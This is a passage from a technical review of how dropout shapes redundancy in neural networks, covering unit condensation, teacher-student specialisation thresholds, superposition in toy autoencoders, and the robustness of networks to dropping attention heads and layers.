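This result is mixed because the effect of dropout on redundancy differs across the three steps. Dropout may have turned near-duplicates into exact duplicates. The second step would have merged most of those units anyway, so dropout would have added little to the total. Dropout may instead have changed the distribution of the weights, making the rounding coarser so that more units looked identical. The experiment doesn't separate these possibilities. The first step also misses parallel units with weights of different lengths, which Zhang and Xu would count as condensed, and dropout acted on only one layer while the count covered the whole network. The result gives some support for the idea that dropout makes units more alike, but it doesn't show that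 a network trained with dropout is more compressible overall.

### Other routes to condensation

Condensation also occurs without dropout, so aligned units are not a reliable sign of it. The best-studied cause is very small initial weights. Xu, Zhang and Zhou explain that all the units in a layer follow the same equation during training. If that equation has fewer stable directions than there are units, many units will settle on the same one. The number of groups of aligned units then typically grows as training continues and the network fits finer detail. Small initial weights slow training, however, and in their comparison dropout reached a low loss sooner.

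Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, can also cause condensation. In *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained 200 ReLUs on four data points, again starting from large weights. The network fitted the data within about 450 passes, but its units were still spread over many directions after 16,000 passes and formed tight groups only by 80,000. Many networks use both dropout and weight decay, so showing that dropout causes alignment requires comparing networks that differ only in dropout.

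Xu and colleagues say research on condensation is in its early stages, and they regard condensation as a tendency that training choices can strengthen or weaken. In a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they found clear groups in the last convolutional layer but much weaker ones in the first. They argue informally that dropout causes condensation because the surviving units have to compensate for the missing ones and so end up with similar functions.

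The penalty can lose its effect in very wide networks. Chizat, Marion and Yesbay (2025), in *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime*, studied networks whose output is the average of their units' outputs. As the layer grows, each unit's share shrinks and the variation from random masks largely averages out. They proved that, in the limit of infinite width, the penalty has an effect only if the learning rate is about as small as one over the width, which is too slow to be practical. At larger learning rates, dropout only makes each step update a random subset of the units, and it no longer pushes their outputs to be identical. This result makes it risky to assume that the same penalty operates in every large network, though it does not contradict Zhang and Xu's experiments, where individual units started with much larger contributions.

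Dropout can also make units less alike when the training data are noisy. *Analytic theory of dropout regularization* (2025) analyzes two units learning the same target direction from noisy examples. The units picked up much of the same noise when trained without dropout, and dropout reduced this overlap.

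## A network whose units stop specialising when dropout is high

Training may not reach the arrangement of units with the lowest dropout penalty. In *Analytic theory of dropout regularization* (2025), Francesco Mori and Francesca Mignacco followed the training process. They found that with enough dropout, units that would normally divide a task among themselves instead all keep doing the same thing.

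### Tracking what each unit has learned

As in some of Zhang and Xu's experiments, a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. The teacher has M hidden units with fixed weights, and the student has K. Each teacher unit detects one feature, so it is clear what the student has to learn.

An input x is a list of N random numbers. Teacher unit n has incoming weights w*ₙ, and student unit i has incoming weights wᵢ. The training answer y and the student's output under a random mask are

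$$y=\sum_{n=1}^{M}g\!\left(\frac{w^*_n\cdot x}{\sqrt N}\right)+\sigma\zeta,\qquad \hat y_b=\sum_{i=1}^{K}b_i\,g\!\left(\frac{w_i\cdot x}{\sqrt N}\right)$$

Here g is an S-shaped function much like tanh, and bᵢ is the mask entry. The term σζ is label noise, a random error of typical size σ in the answers. All the output weights stay at 1. Rescaling by q happens only after training, as in the original version of dropout.

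The student trains on each example only once, so it can't memorise a training set. But every update still moves its weights slightly towards fitting the noise in the latest example.

Two kinds of overlap describe the state of training. Rᵢₙ = wᵢ·w*ₙ/N measures how much student unit i has learned of teacher unit n, and Qᵢₖ = wᵢ·wₖ/N measures how similar two student units are. Each teacher unit has an overlap of 1 with itself and 0 with the others, so a student unit that perfectly copies teacher unit 1 has an overlap of 1 with that unit and 0 with every other teacher unit.

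When N is very large, random fluctuations in the overlaps average out, and the overlaps follow a set of differential equations. Goldt, Advani and colleagues proved this for training without dropout in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (2019). Mori and Mignacco extended the equations to include dropout masks. An effect that needs one particular unit to be on is multiplied by q, and one that needs two is multiplied by q². With two student units and one teacher unit, five numbers describe the whole course of training, even though the student has 2N weights. The predictions closely matched a simulated network with 50,000 inputs.

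### The plateau

Early in training, the student's error falls quickly and then stalls. On this plateau, every student unit overlaps equally with every teacher unit. Without dropout, the student eventually leaves the plateau and specialises, with each unit moving towards a different teacher unit. The overlaps below are for two student and two teacher units, with a very small learning rate and no label noise.

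| | Overlap with teacher unit 1 | Overlap with teacher unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Student unit 1, on the plateau | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Student unit 2, on the plateau | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Student unit 1, after specialising | 1 | 0 |
| Student unit 2, after specialising | 0 | 1 |

On the plateau, the two student units are identical, each detecting a blend of the two features. The error is still surprisingly low, at about 0.012 (half the mean squared difference from the teacher), compared with 0.33 for a network that always outputs zero. Specialising can therefore reduce the error by only about another 0.012.

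The plateau is unstable, so it doesn't last. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) summarises the standard explanation, due to Saad and Solla. Units that are exactly alike stay alike, but small initial differences between units grow exponentially until each unit has its own role.

### Why dropout can make the plateau stable

Suppose one of the two units shifts slightly towards teacher unit 1 and the other shifts equally towards teacher unit 2. With both units on, the changes in their outputs almost cancel, leaving a small improvement in fit. When a mask leaves only one of them on, nothing cancels its change, and the error rises. The same penalty on unequal outputs produced condensation in the previous section.

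The benefit and the penalty of specialising both grow with the square of the difference between the units, so starting with a smaller difference doesn't change which is larger, but raising the dropout rate does. Below a critical keep probability, the penalty is larger and any small difference decays. The units then stay on the plateau however long training continues.

Mori and Mignacco located this threshold with a linear stability analysis. They perturbed the plateau slightly, kept only the terms proportional to the perturbation, and checked whether any of them grew. Their result covers equal numbers of student and teacher units (K = M) in the limit of a small learning rate, where label noise has no effect. In that case, their equations reduce to a single condition. The units specialise only if

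$$1-q<\frac{s}{2s^2-1+2\sqrt{s^4-s^2+M^2}},\qquad s=1+(M-1)q$$

where s is the average number of units that are on when a given unit is on. Mori and Mignacco plot the threshold as a curve, and solving the condition gives these values.

| Units in each network | Critical keep probability | Average number of units dropped per step at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.27 |
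| 5 | 0.95 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.26 |

The critical dropout rate approaches 1/(4M) as the networks grow, so specialisation fails once dropout removes more than about a quarter of a unit per step on average. Mori and Mignacco solved the full equations numerically with a learning rate of 0.01 and no label noise, and the results closely matched the curve for the critical rate.

The threshold is so low that a dropout rate of 0.2 would prevent specialisation in every network in the table, and 0.5 is common in practice. Yet real networks trained at 0.5 develop different units, such as the stroke and spot detectors that Srivastava and colleagues found. The model favours sharing unusually strongly because the blended units can already perform most of the task. It also has no spare units, so backing up one feature means losing part of another. The thresholds probably don't carry over to ordinary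 networks, but the trade-off between the benefits and drawbacks of sharing may well.

This redundancy is also unhelpful because the network copies a blend of the two features instead of learning each one separately and copying it. The linear network similarly lost its weaker feature at high dropout rates. Even above the threshold, the units match different teacher units only imperfectly.

### Two units learning the same feature

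With two student units and one teacher unit, there is only one feature to learn, so duplicating it doesn't displace another. Specialisation here means that one student unit represents the feature and the other becomes inactive. The same stability calculation, again with a small learning rate, gives a threshold of about 0.89. Below it, both units continue to represent the feature, so dropout preserves a duplicate role that ordinary training would remove.

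Mori and Mignacco studied the two copies at a keep probability of 0.68, with a much larger learning rate of 1 and label noise of σ = 0.3. Both student units moved towards the teacher's weights, but each also picked up a random error:

$$w_i=R_{i1}\,w^*_1+\tilde w_i$$

The first part is the signal, and w̃ᵢ is the error, which is perpendicular to it. Adding the units' outputs averages their errors, which helps only if the errors differ. If two errors are equally large and have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is (1 + ρ)/2 times the variance of one, so averaging halves the variance when the errors are independent and doesn't reduce it when they are identical.

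Without dropout, the two units' noise overlaps because both learn from the same example at every step. With q = 0.68, both are on in 46% of steps and exactly one is on in 44%. The steps with only one unit on give each unit some noise of its own. For a student that starts with zero weights, the equations give an initial correlation between the units' errors of exactly q, so it is 1 without dropout and 0.68 with it. The lower correlation would reduce the variance of the average by 16%.

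Dropout also makes each unit miss about a third of its updates, so the units end up less well aligned with the teacher. But in this experiment the reduction in shared noise mattered more, and the student with dropout had a substantially lower error.

This explains how dropout can make units both more and less alike. The units share a feature but have different errors, so a measure of their overall similarity mixes two opposite effects. In *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025) showed that dropout can make units less alike. They cloned a trained network's units, and the clones drifted apart with dropout but not under ordinary training.

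Averaging also explains why redrawing the mask matters. In *Analysis of dropout learning regarded as ensemble learning*, Hara, Saitoh and Shouno (2017) compared a network of 100 hidden units, trained using dropout with q = 0.5, to the average of two separate 50-unit networks. The dropout network had the lower test error, which they attributed to training a different half of the units at every step. But it did no better than an ordinary network of the same size with a penalty on large weights, so a good result from dropout isn't by itself evidence of useful copies.

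### The best amount of dropout

Averaging helps more when the answers are noisier. Mori and Mignacco derived the best keep probability for the start of training, when the student's weights are still close to zero. For two student units, one teacher unit and a learning rate of 1, their formula gives the following values.

| Label noise σ | Best keep probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 |
| 0.3 | 0.77 |
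| 1 | 0.34 |

The best keep probability also falls as the student gets more units. However, a lower learning rate reduces noise too. If one chooses the learning rate and keep probability together, the best choice at the start of training is no dropout. The case for dropout in this model therefore depends partly on the learning rate being too high.

The plateau shows a weaker version of the same pattern. In the limit of a small learning rate, the units pick up no noise, and the best keep probability for two student units and one teacher unit is 0.93. With a learning rate of 0.1, an approximate correction puts the best keep probability at about 0.93 without label noise and 0.88 with label noise of σ = 0.3.

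In longer runs, whether units can specialise also matters. Mori and Mignacco compared keep probabilities (q) from 0.7 to 1 in this same case, with a learning rate of 0.1. When the label noise was low (σ = 0.1), little or no dropout was best throughout. When it was high (σ = 1), two unspecialised copies at q = 0.7 did better than a specialised student at q = 0.96. At σ = 0.7, the best amount of dropout depended on training time. More dropout gave a lower error before specialisation, but less dropout gave a lower error in the end because it let the units specialise.

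In a follow-up, *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning*, Mignacco and Mori (2025) calculated how best to vary the keep probability during a short run with the same two student units. The best schedule starts with no dropout, while both units quickly learn copies of the signal, and then gradually lowers the keep probability, which makes their errors less alike. The fall is earlier and steeper when the labels are noisier.

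### An experiment in which surplus units shrank

An earlier study, Hara's *Analysis of Dropout in Online Learning* (2017), appears to support the opposite conclusion. Hara simulated a student with four hidden units learning from a teacher with two, again using fresh examples. Unlike Mori and Mignacco, Hara trained the output weights and added no label noise.

All four student units started with incoming weights of squared length 1, the same as the teacher's. With dropout, two stayed at that length and the other two fell to about 0.5 by the end of the run. Hara concluded that the shrinking two would eventually vanish and that dropout eliminates redundant weights. If so, dropout made the surplus units idle instead of turning them into copies.

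The evidence for this is fairly weak. A squared length of 0.5 is well above zero, and the output weights of the surplus units were still fluctuating, so those units could affect the output. Some units also shrank in the run without dropout. Hara doesn't state the dropout rate, which makes the result hard to compare with the threshold above. The student also hadn't learned the task well. Its mean squared error settled around 0.1, while always answering zero would give about 0.17.

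Hara's other experiment looks more like units sharing a feature. The two teacher units were identical, so there was only one feature to learn. Under dropout, student units quickly aligned with that feature or pointed in exactly the opposite direction, which can be equivalent, as with Zhang and Xu's tanh units.

Hara trained the output weights, while Mori and Mignacco did not. This might explain why their results disagree, but Goldt and colleagues tested the same difference without dropout and found the reverse pattern.

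| | Output weights fixed | Output weights trained |
|---|---|---|
| No dropout | Surplus units lose their role (Goldt and colleagues) | Several units copy each teacher unit (Goldt and colleagues) |
| Dropout | Copies persist below the threshold (Mori and Mignacco) | Two surplus units shrink, but not to zero (Hara) |

Without dropout, if all output weights are fixed at 1, two full-strength copies of a teacher unit give twice the right output. Smaller incoming weights can compensate, but they also change the shape of the copies' response, so one full-strength unit and one idle unit match the teacher better. If the output weights can change, two copies can each supply half the output and match the teacher exactly.

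Goldt and colleagues saw duplicated roles in a student network with five units that learned from a teacher with two. Two student units copied one teacher unit, three copied the other, and the output weights in each group added up to roughly the output weight of the teacher unit they copied. The copies averaged out label noise, so larger students had lower errors. This happened without dropout, so noisy labels and trainable output weights can be enough to produce duplicated roles.

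On this account, Hara's student network should have spread the work across several units, particularly since dropout further penalises relying on one unit. It may not have done so partly because the labels had no noise, which left less noise for copies of a unit to average out. But the dropout penalty would still favour sharing, so the lack of label noise can't be the whole explanation.

Training may also have got stuck in an arrangement that wasn't the best one. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) showed that the noise in ordinary training can attract units towards two simple states. In one, two units have identical weights, and in the other, a unit's incoming and outgoing weights are all zero. Ordinary training can't leave either state once it gets there.

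Dropout's random masks separate identical units, as Joudaki and colleagues observed, but don't revive a unit whose weights are all zero. This could favour elimination in a network like Hara's, where the output weights can also shrink. Elimination can't happen in Mori and Mignacco's network, where the output weights stay at 1 and a unit with zero incoming weights still receives updates. Nobody has tested this explanation, which would require running Hara's student for longer, from several starting points, with and without label noise.

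## A small autoencoder with more features than units

A layer with spare units can copy a feature with little loss, but when there are fewer units than features, a copy may take up room that another feature could use. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built the standard small example of such a layer in *Toy Models of Superposition*, and two researchers later added dropout to it. Dropout mostly reduced the number of features the network represented, with no clear sign that it created copies.

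### The toy model

The network is an autoencoder with tied weights. It compresses a list of feature values x into a smaller hidden layer h, then tries to recover the original values:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b)$$

Column wᵢ of W is the direction of feature i. Its entries are the strengths with which that feature drives each hidden unit. The vector b contains the biases. The hidden units are linear, so the only ReLUs are at the output. Each feature is either off (zero) or takes a random value between 0 and 1. Features are sparse if they are usually off and dense if usually on. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by the importance the experimenter assigns to each feature.

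Without the ReLUs, the best such network represents only as many features as it has units. With ReLUs, the network can represent more features by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. This overlap causes interference, where one feature's activity shows up in another feature's output.

The simplest case has two features and one hidden unit, with weights of 1 and −1. If only feature A is on, with a value of 1, the hidden unit's activation is 1, so the output for A is 1. The output for B would be −1, but the ReLU turns it into 0. The same happens in reverse when only B is on. The network fails only when both are on, because they cancel in the hidden unit.

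*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) calculates the benefit of keeping both features when each is always 0 or 1. If each feature is on with probability a, independently of the other, ignoring one gives a mean squared error of a, while keeping both gives 2a². When each is on a tenth of the time, the errors are 0.1 and 0.02.

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with five features and two hidden units. When the features were dense, the networks represented only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. When the features were very sparse, the networks represented all five, in directions that formed a regular pentagon. As sparsity increased in larger networks, superposition first appeared as antipodal pairs, in which two features have exactly opposite directions, as in the one-unit example.

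### Adding dropout to the hidden layer

In the LessWrong post *Superposition and Dropout*, Pona repeated these experiments with dropout on the hidden units. With five features and two units, superposition still increased with sparsity, but the network never represented all five features and formed no arrangement more complex than antipodal pairs. Each pair lined up with one unit, which was positive for one feature and negative for the other. Each feature therefore depended on a single unit, with no redundancy, and losing that unit erased the feature.

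When the features were very sparse, a dropout rate of 0.4 also reduced superposition in networks with 20 features and five units, but it made them noticeably less accurate. At a rate of 0.15, both accuracy and superposition were between the levels seen with no dropout and with a rate of 0.4.

Pona ran two tests of whether poor training explained the result, since a network that has learned less might represent fewer features. Training the dropout networks for longer did not bring them up to the ordinary network's performance, so dropout was not just slowing their learning. An ordinary network trained only until it matched the dropout network's performance still had much more superposition.

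The one exception came when the features were dense and differed in importance. Dropout networks then represented some of the less important features weakly, while ordinary networks left them out. This didn't happen when all the features were equally important. Pona's tentative explanation is that overlapping features interfere strongly only when dropout leaves both intact, so a little overlap does less harm under dropout.

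Pona also measured hidden dimensions per feature, the number of units divided by Σ‖wᵢ‖². Antipodal pairs with directions of length 1 give a value of 1/2. Dropout raised this value when the features were sparse, as expected if dropout reduced superposition, but lowered it when they were dense.

The measure is hard to interpret because it depends on the lengths of the directions as well as on how many features the network represents. If every squared length in a set of antipodal pairs fell from 1 to 0.6, the measure would rise from 0.5 to 0.83, even though the network would still represent the same features in the same directions. Dropout can cause this shrinkage, as it did in the linear network. Pona's plots of the individual directions are better evidence.

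### Which directions the features take

As in the linear network, rotating the toy model's hidden layer leaves its output unchanged, so without dropout the units have no special status. Dropout removes individual units, so it could make some rotations better than others. Neel Nanda included this question in *200 COP in MI: Exploring Polysemanticity and Superposition*, a list of open problems for interpretability researchers, and another LessWrong user worked on it.

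In this second study, all the features were equally important. The study trained many networks with two hidden units and recorded the direction of the longest feature vector in each. Without dropout, these directions were spread evenly around the circle. With dropout and features that were on 20% of the time, the distribution of directions depended on the dropout rate.

| Dropout rate | Feature directions |
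|---|---|
| None | No preference |
| Low | Tended to avoid the unit axes |
| Above about 50% | Tended to line up with the unit axes |

In larger networks, sparse features also aligned with the axes at high dropout rates. With dense features, the effect was much weaker or absent. Dropout also generally reduced superposition in these networks, although at some low dropout rates and levels of sparsity they used slightly fewer dimensions per feature than networks trained without dropout.

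The two studies disagree about when alignment begins, since Pona's networks were already aligned at a rate of 0.4. This may be because the features in the networks Pona plotted differed in importance. Pona also trained networks with equally important features but did not report whether those features lined up with the units.

### Why copying needs spare width

Pona suggested that dropout discourages superposition because a feature spread over several units is more likely to lose at least one of them. If a feature uses n units, the chance that dropout removes none of them is qⁿ, which falls quickly as n grows.

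But the size of the disturbance matters too. As in the linear network, n units that share a feature equally give an output variance of λ/n. These are the values at a dropout rate of 0.2, where λ is 0.25.

| Units sharing the feature | Chance that all of them stay on | Variance of the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.05 |

Spreading a feature over five units makes dropout much more likely to disturb it, but cuts the variance to a fifth. Training minimises squared error, which depends on the variance and not on how often the feature is disturbed, so training favours spreading. Pona's explanation therefore can't be right as it stands.

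A better explanation is that spreading takes up room. Suppose two features have directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, and the output is linear. We turn on one feature at a time, with a value of 1, and add up the variance that dropout causes in both outputs.

| Arrangement | Variance in the feature's own output | Variance in the other output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two units, one for each feature | λ | 0 | λ |
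| Two units, both shared | λ/2 | λ/2 | λ |
| Four units, two for each feature | λ/2 | 0 | λ/2 |

In the second row, features A and B have directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). When both units are on, A's effects on B's output cancel, but when dropout removes one unit, some of A's activity leaks into B's output. Sharing the units halves the noise in A's own output, but this leak adds the same amount back. Only the extra units in the third row reduce the total noise.

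This follows from the penalty Mianjy and colleagues derived for the linear autoencoder. For an equalised layer of r units that represents k such features, the penalty is λk²/r, or λk/r per feature. A layer of 20 units could represent 20 features with a penalty of λ each, or 10 features with a penalty of λ/2 each. Copying therefore needs spare width, because a full layer can reduce the penalty only by representing fewer features or representing them more weakly.

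This account fits the parity experiment in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, which used layers of 16 to 128 units. Dropout reduced the number of features most sharply in the narrow layers, which had the least room for redundancy.

### What the ReLUs change

The linear calculation can't fully explain the toy model, where superposition depends on the ReLUs. Adding dropout to the example with two features and one unit gives a more direct test. When a single feature is on, the lowest error the unit can achieve is p, because the feature is lost whenever dropout removes the unit. The mean squared errors are then

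$$\text{one feature kept: } a+ap,\qquad \text{both kept: } 2a(1-a)p+2a^2$$

The difference between them is aq(1 − 2a), so dropout multiplies the advantage of superposition by q but never reverses it. For features that are active a tenth of the time, the advantage falls from 0.08 without dropout to 0.048 at a dropout rate of 0.4. This agrees with Pona's finding that antipodal pairs survived.

The pentagon loses more of its advantage when dropout removes one of the two units, because features that pointed in different directions can become identical. For example, two corners of a pentagon might be at (−0.81, 0.59) and (−0.81, −0.59). Without the second unit, each of these features activates the other's output as strongly as its own. Antipodal pairs that lie along the unit axes avoid this interference, since losing a unit erases two features but leaves the other two unchanged.

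To compare the two arrangements, suppose exactly one of five equally important features is on at a time, with a value of 1, and the biases are zero. These are the squared errors summed over the five cases, with the best overall scale for the weights.

| Arrangement | No dropout | Dropout rate of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.80 | 2.53 |
| Two antipodal pairs, fifth feature left out | 1.00 | 2.60 |

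The pentagon still has the lower error, but the gap has fallen from 0.20 to 0.07. In Pona's networks, several features could be on at once and the fifth was less important than the others. Either difference could be enough to make the antipodal pairs better, but this calculation doesn't prove that either was.

Alignment with the unit axes is harder to explain. The linear calculation gives the same total noise whether two features share two units or have one each, so it predicts no preference. The ReLUs can create a preference, but for directions away from the axes. When two features share two units, the leak from one feature into the other's output is positive half the time and negative half the time, and the ReLU removes the negative half. This reduces the total noise from λ to 3λ/4.

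That matches the second study's result at low dropout rates. It may also explain why dense features showed little effect, because when both features are on, their outputs are usually positive and the ReLU removes less. But the same argument favours sharing at every dropout rate, so it doesn't predict the alignment above 50%. It also doesn't apply directly to antipodal pairs, where a leak that is negative for one feature is positive for its opposite.

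The weak extra features are another failure. Dropout removed weak features in the linear network, but in Pona's dense networks it added weak representations of unimportant features. The two cases are not exactly comparable, because the features in the linear network differed in strength, while those in Pona's networks differed in how much their errors counted.

### Redundancy between layers

A commenter on Pona's post had expected dropout to increase superposition. After seeing the results, the commenter suggested that dropout might reduce overlap within a layer while adding redundancy between layers, so that if one layer failed to compute something, a later layer could compute it again. Pona replied that the effect was probably more complex in transformers with several layers, but had not tested them. The toy model can't test the idea because it has only one hidden layer.

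Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, consider what dropout does to information as it passes through many layers. They treat each layer as a noisy channel with capacity C, the most information it could carry without dropout. If the network has no redundancy, each layer loses a fraction p of whatever reaches it. If each layer can instead repair the losses from the one before, they no longer accumulate. After L layers, the capacities are roughly

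$$\text{no redundancy: } Cq^{L},\qquad \text{with error correction: } Cq$$

At a dropout rate of 0.2, five layers would carry 33% of the original capacity without redundancy and 80% with it. The remaining 20% goes to error correction, so the network can't use it for new information. The proof gives the capacity of a single dropout layer with independent units. The result for many layers also requires each layer to recover the message and encode it again, which a trained network might not be able to do.

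They tested part of this account by training a very deep network to preserve information about its input under dropout. Their estimates of the mutual information between the input and each layer did not show the exponential decay that the first formula predicts. The network had therefore learned some protection against dropout, although in this task any information would be lost without it.

Marshall and Kirchner also trained an image autoencoder at different dropout rates. They calculated the eigenvalues of each layer's covariance matrix, which measure how much the layer's activity varies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. For example, if 100 units were copies of five signals, only five eigenvalues would be above zero. Higher dropout rates generally made the eigenvalues fall off faster. In the middle and late layers, the fall also looked more like a step, which they interpret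 as a sign of error correction. Random combinations of a layer's units also explained more of the variation in the input when the dropout rate was higher.

These results show that dropout concentrated the network's activity in fewer directions. Copies would have this effect, but so would units that carry sums of other units' activations, or a network that represented fewer features. The eigenvalues alone aren't enough to distinguish these possibilities.

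*Superposition as Lossy Compression* found fewer features with dropout. It interprets Marshall and Kirchner's work as showing that dropout makes units polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated features. The paper distinguishes polysemanticity from superposition. When two features share two units, for example, both units are polysemantic, but there is no superposition because the layer has as many units as features. Dropout could therefore make individual units respond to more features while the layer as a whole represents fewer. Marshall and Kirchner argued on theoretical grounds that dropout makes units polysemantic, but they did not count how many features each unit responded to.

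## Networks trained and tested with parts missing

Researchers can read a toy autoencoder's features from its weights, but this is much harder in a large network, so they more often rely on ablation. If dropout creates redundant features, networks trained with it should tolerate losing more of their parts. They usually do, but the protection depends on which parts dropout removed during training.

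### Removing units in growing numbers

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, set units to zero one after another in random order and tracked how accuracy fell. They expected dropout to help only up to a point. A network with spare capacity can guard against dropout by copying a unit's information to other units, but it gains little from making more copies than the dropout rate requires.

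To illustrate this argument, suppose a feature survives if at least one copy does, and the network learns just enough copies for dropout to erase them all on at most 1% of training steps.

| Dropout rate in training | Copies needed | Features lost when half the units are missing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 25% |
| 0.2 | 3 | 12.5% |
| 0.3 | 4 | 6.3% |

Morcos and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 2,048 units on MNIST at these three dropout rates. Some networks learned the true labels, and others learned randomly shuffled labels, which follow no pattern and have to be memorised. Both kinds lost little accuracy on their training images until the share of missing units passed the dropout rate used in training. Beyond that, accuracy on shuffled labels soon dropped, while the networks with true labels stayed much more accurate.

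The copying argument fits the networks that memorised shuffled labels. It doesn't fit the others, because those trained at a dropout rate of 0.1 were about as robust as those trained at 0.3, even though they should have had fewer copies. Digits are easy to classify with 2,048 units per layer, so these networks may have had far more units than they needed. Every network in this experiment was trained with dropout, so we can't tell how much of the robustness came from dropout.

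The small networks of Proca and colleagues and of Gutknecht and colleagues do provide that comparison, and dropout made them more robust.

In *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks*, Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley (2026) varied the dropout rates in training and testing separately. Their MNIST networks had two to five hidden layers of 50 to 200 units. They located each network's breaking point by changing the amount of training data. Below that point, more training images lowered the loss on new images, and above it they raised the loss.

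Networks trained at a dropout rate of 0.1 reached this point at a test rate of about 0.6. Withstanding a test rate of 0.7 required a training rate above about 0.25. More dropout in training gave more protection, and the networks withstood much more removal in testing than was used in training. At training rates above about 0.7, the networks barely learned.

Unlike Morcos and colleagues, Pan and colleagues found that the dropout rate used in training mattered even with true labels. Pan and colleagues used much narrower layers, with less spare capacity, and measured loss on new images, which is more sensitive than accuracy on training images.

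### Robustness from batch normalisation

Networks can become robust to losing units even if no units are removed during training. Batch normalisation, a common training method, rescales each unit's activity to a standard mean and spread across a batch of examples, without switching any units off. Morcos and colleagues trained 11-layer image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with and without it, then removed filters at random. The networks trained with batch normalisation were consistently and substantially more robust.

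Their filters were also less selective for single classes, but each carried more information about the class. If the whole layer carried about as much information as before, its degree of redundancy, r̄, must have been higher. Morcos and colleagues didn't calculate r̄, but their results suggest that batch normalisation can increase redundancy as well as robustness. Comparisons of networks with and without dropout therefore need to keep batch normalisation the same.

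### Dropping attention heads

Ordinary dropout switches off individual numbers in an attention head's output. *Scheduled DropHead* (Zhou, Ge and colleagues, 2020) instead dropped whole heads at random to try to fix a known problem in transformers, where a few heads dominate and the rest contribute little.

Training with a head dropout rate of 0.2 raised the BLEU score of an English-to-German translation model with 16 heads per attention component from 28.7 to 29.2. BLEU measures similarity to human translations. The score reached 29.4 when the rate started high, fell to zero early in training and then climbed again. Ordinary dropout on the attention components left the score at 28.7. Head dropout at a rate of 0.1 also improved accuracy on most of the text classification tasks tested.

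To test reliance on single heads, the researchers found the head in each layer whose removal lowered BLEU the most, then averaged those losses across layers.

| Type of attention | No head dropout | Constant rate | Varying rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the source sentence | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| From the translation to the source | 1.05 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Within the translation | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

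The model trained with the varying rate scored about 28.7 BLEU even after losing its most important head of the second type, matching the intact ordinary model. The models with head dropout also kept more of their BLEU score as Zhou and colleagues pruned more heads, starting with the least important.

Head dropout made the model less dependent on its most important heads, but other heads may not have learned the same roles. As in the equalised linear network, the work may just have become more evenly divided, so that the most important heads each did a smaller share of it.

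To look for overlap more directly, Zhang, Loweimi and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Attention Head Removal*, randomly removed attention heads while training speech-recognition models. They found that removal rates between 0.1 and 0.2 worked best. On recorded telephone conversations, a rate of 0.125 reduced the share of words the model got wrong from 9.0% to 8.6%. On recorded meetings, a rate of 0.1 reduced it from 25.8% to 24.6%.

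Zhang and colleagues then compared the attention patterns of every pair of heads in the same layer. A head's attention pattern is how much it draws on each position in the input. The patterns were more alike in a model trained with head removal at a rate of 0.1 than in an ordinary one. The researchers concluded that removal had forced every head to learn the most essential patterns.

This is better evidence of overlapping roles than a pruning test, because it comes from the intact network. It isn't conclusive, since two heads can read from the same positions and pass on different information. Zhang and colleagues kept every head on during testing, so they didn't measure whether the more similar heads could replace each other.

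### Dropping layers

If a transformer skips a layer, the residual stream passes unchanged to the next layer. Fan, Grave and Joulin (2019), in *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout*, used this to train models that people could later shorten. Their method, LayerDrop, skips each layer at random, usually at a rate of 0.2. They said they wanted to "induce group redundancy".

One model trained with LayerDrop had 16 layers and learned to predict text from Wikipedia. With every other layer removed, its perplexity on held-out text was 20.78. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Further training of the remaining eight layers improved it only to 20.56. A model trained without LayerDrop did badly after the same kind of pruning.

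Training with a dropout rate of 0.2 removed about three of the 16 layers at a time, but the trained model could still work without eight. Higher dropout rates during training still helped with heavy pruning, and Fan and colleagues recommended 0.5 for very small final models. This agrees with Pan and colleagues' results for units.

Fan and colleagues also removed layers from RoBERTa, a language model for classification and similar tasks. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the pruned model scored 82.9% with six layers left, compared with 82.3% for a six-layer model trained from scratch. With three layers left, the scores were 78.6% and 78.1%. On a paraphrase test, however, the three-layer pruned model scored 75.1 and the one trained from scratch scored 79.4. The pruned models were trained further on each task, so their scores partly reflect relearning.

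The pattern of removal mattered as well as the amount. Removing every other layer worked well, but removing a block of neighbouring layers hurt performance, especially when the block was the first or last half of the model. The model depended most on its first and last layers.

In *Don't Drop Dropout*, Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues (2026) studied these patterns in language models with up to 8.2 billion parameters. Some models had dropout only on every other layer, while in others the rate rose steadily from zero at the first layer to a maximum at the last. Models trained with dropout on alternate layers were the most robust to skipping layers in the middle, but were no more robust to stopping early, which removes all the layers after a certain point. Training with rates that rose with depth did make models more robust to stopping early.

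This makes sense because stopping early removes a run of consecutive layers, while dropping only alternate layers never removes two neighbours at once. When the dropout rate rises with depth, training often drops several late layers together, which prepares the model to produce an answer without them.

The largest direct comparison used models with 3.9 billion parameters and 40 layers. The dropout rate increased with depth, up to 0.8, and fell to zero over the course of training. These are the losses on held-out text.

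| Layers in use | No layer dropout | Layer dropout |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.732 | 1.745 |
| Every other layer skipped | 6.446 | 2.129 |
| Last quarter skipped | 3.834 | 2.143 |

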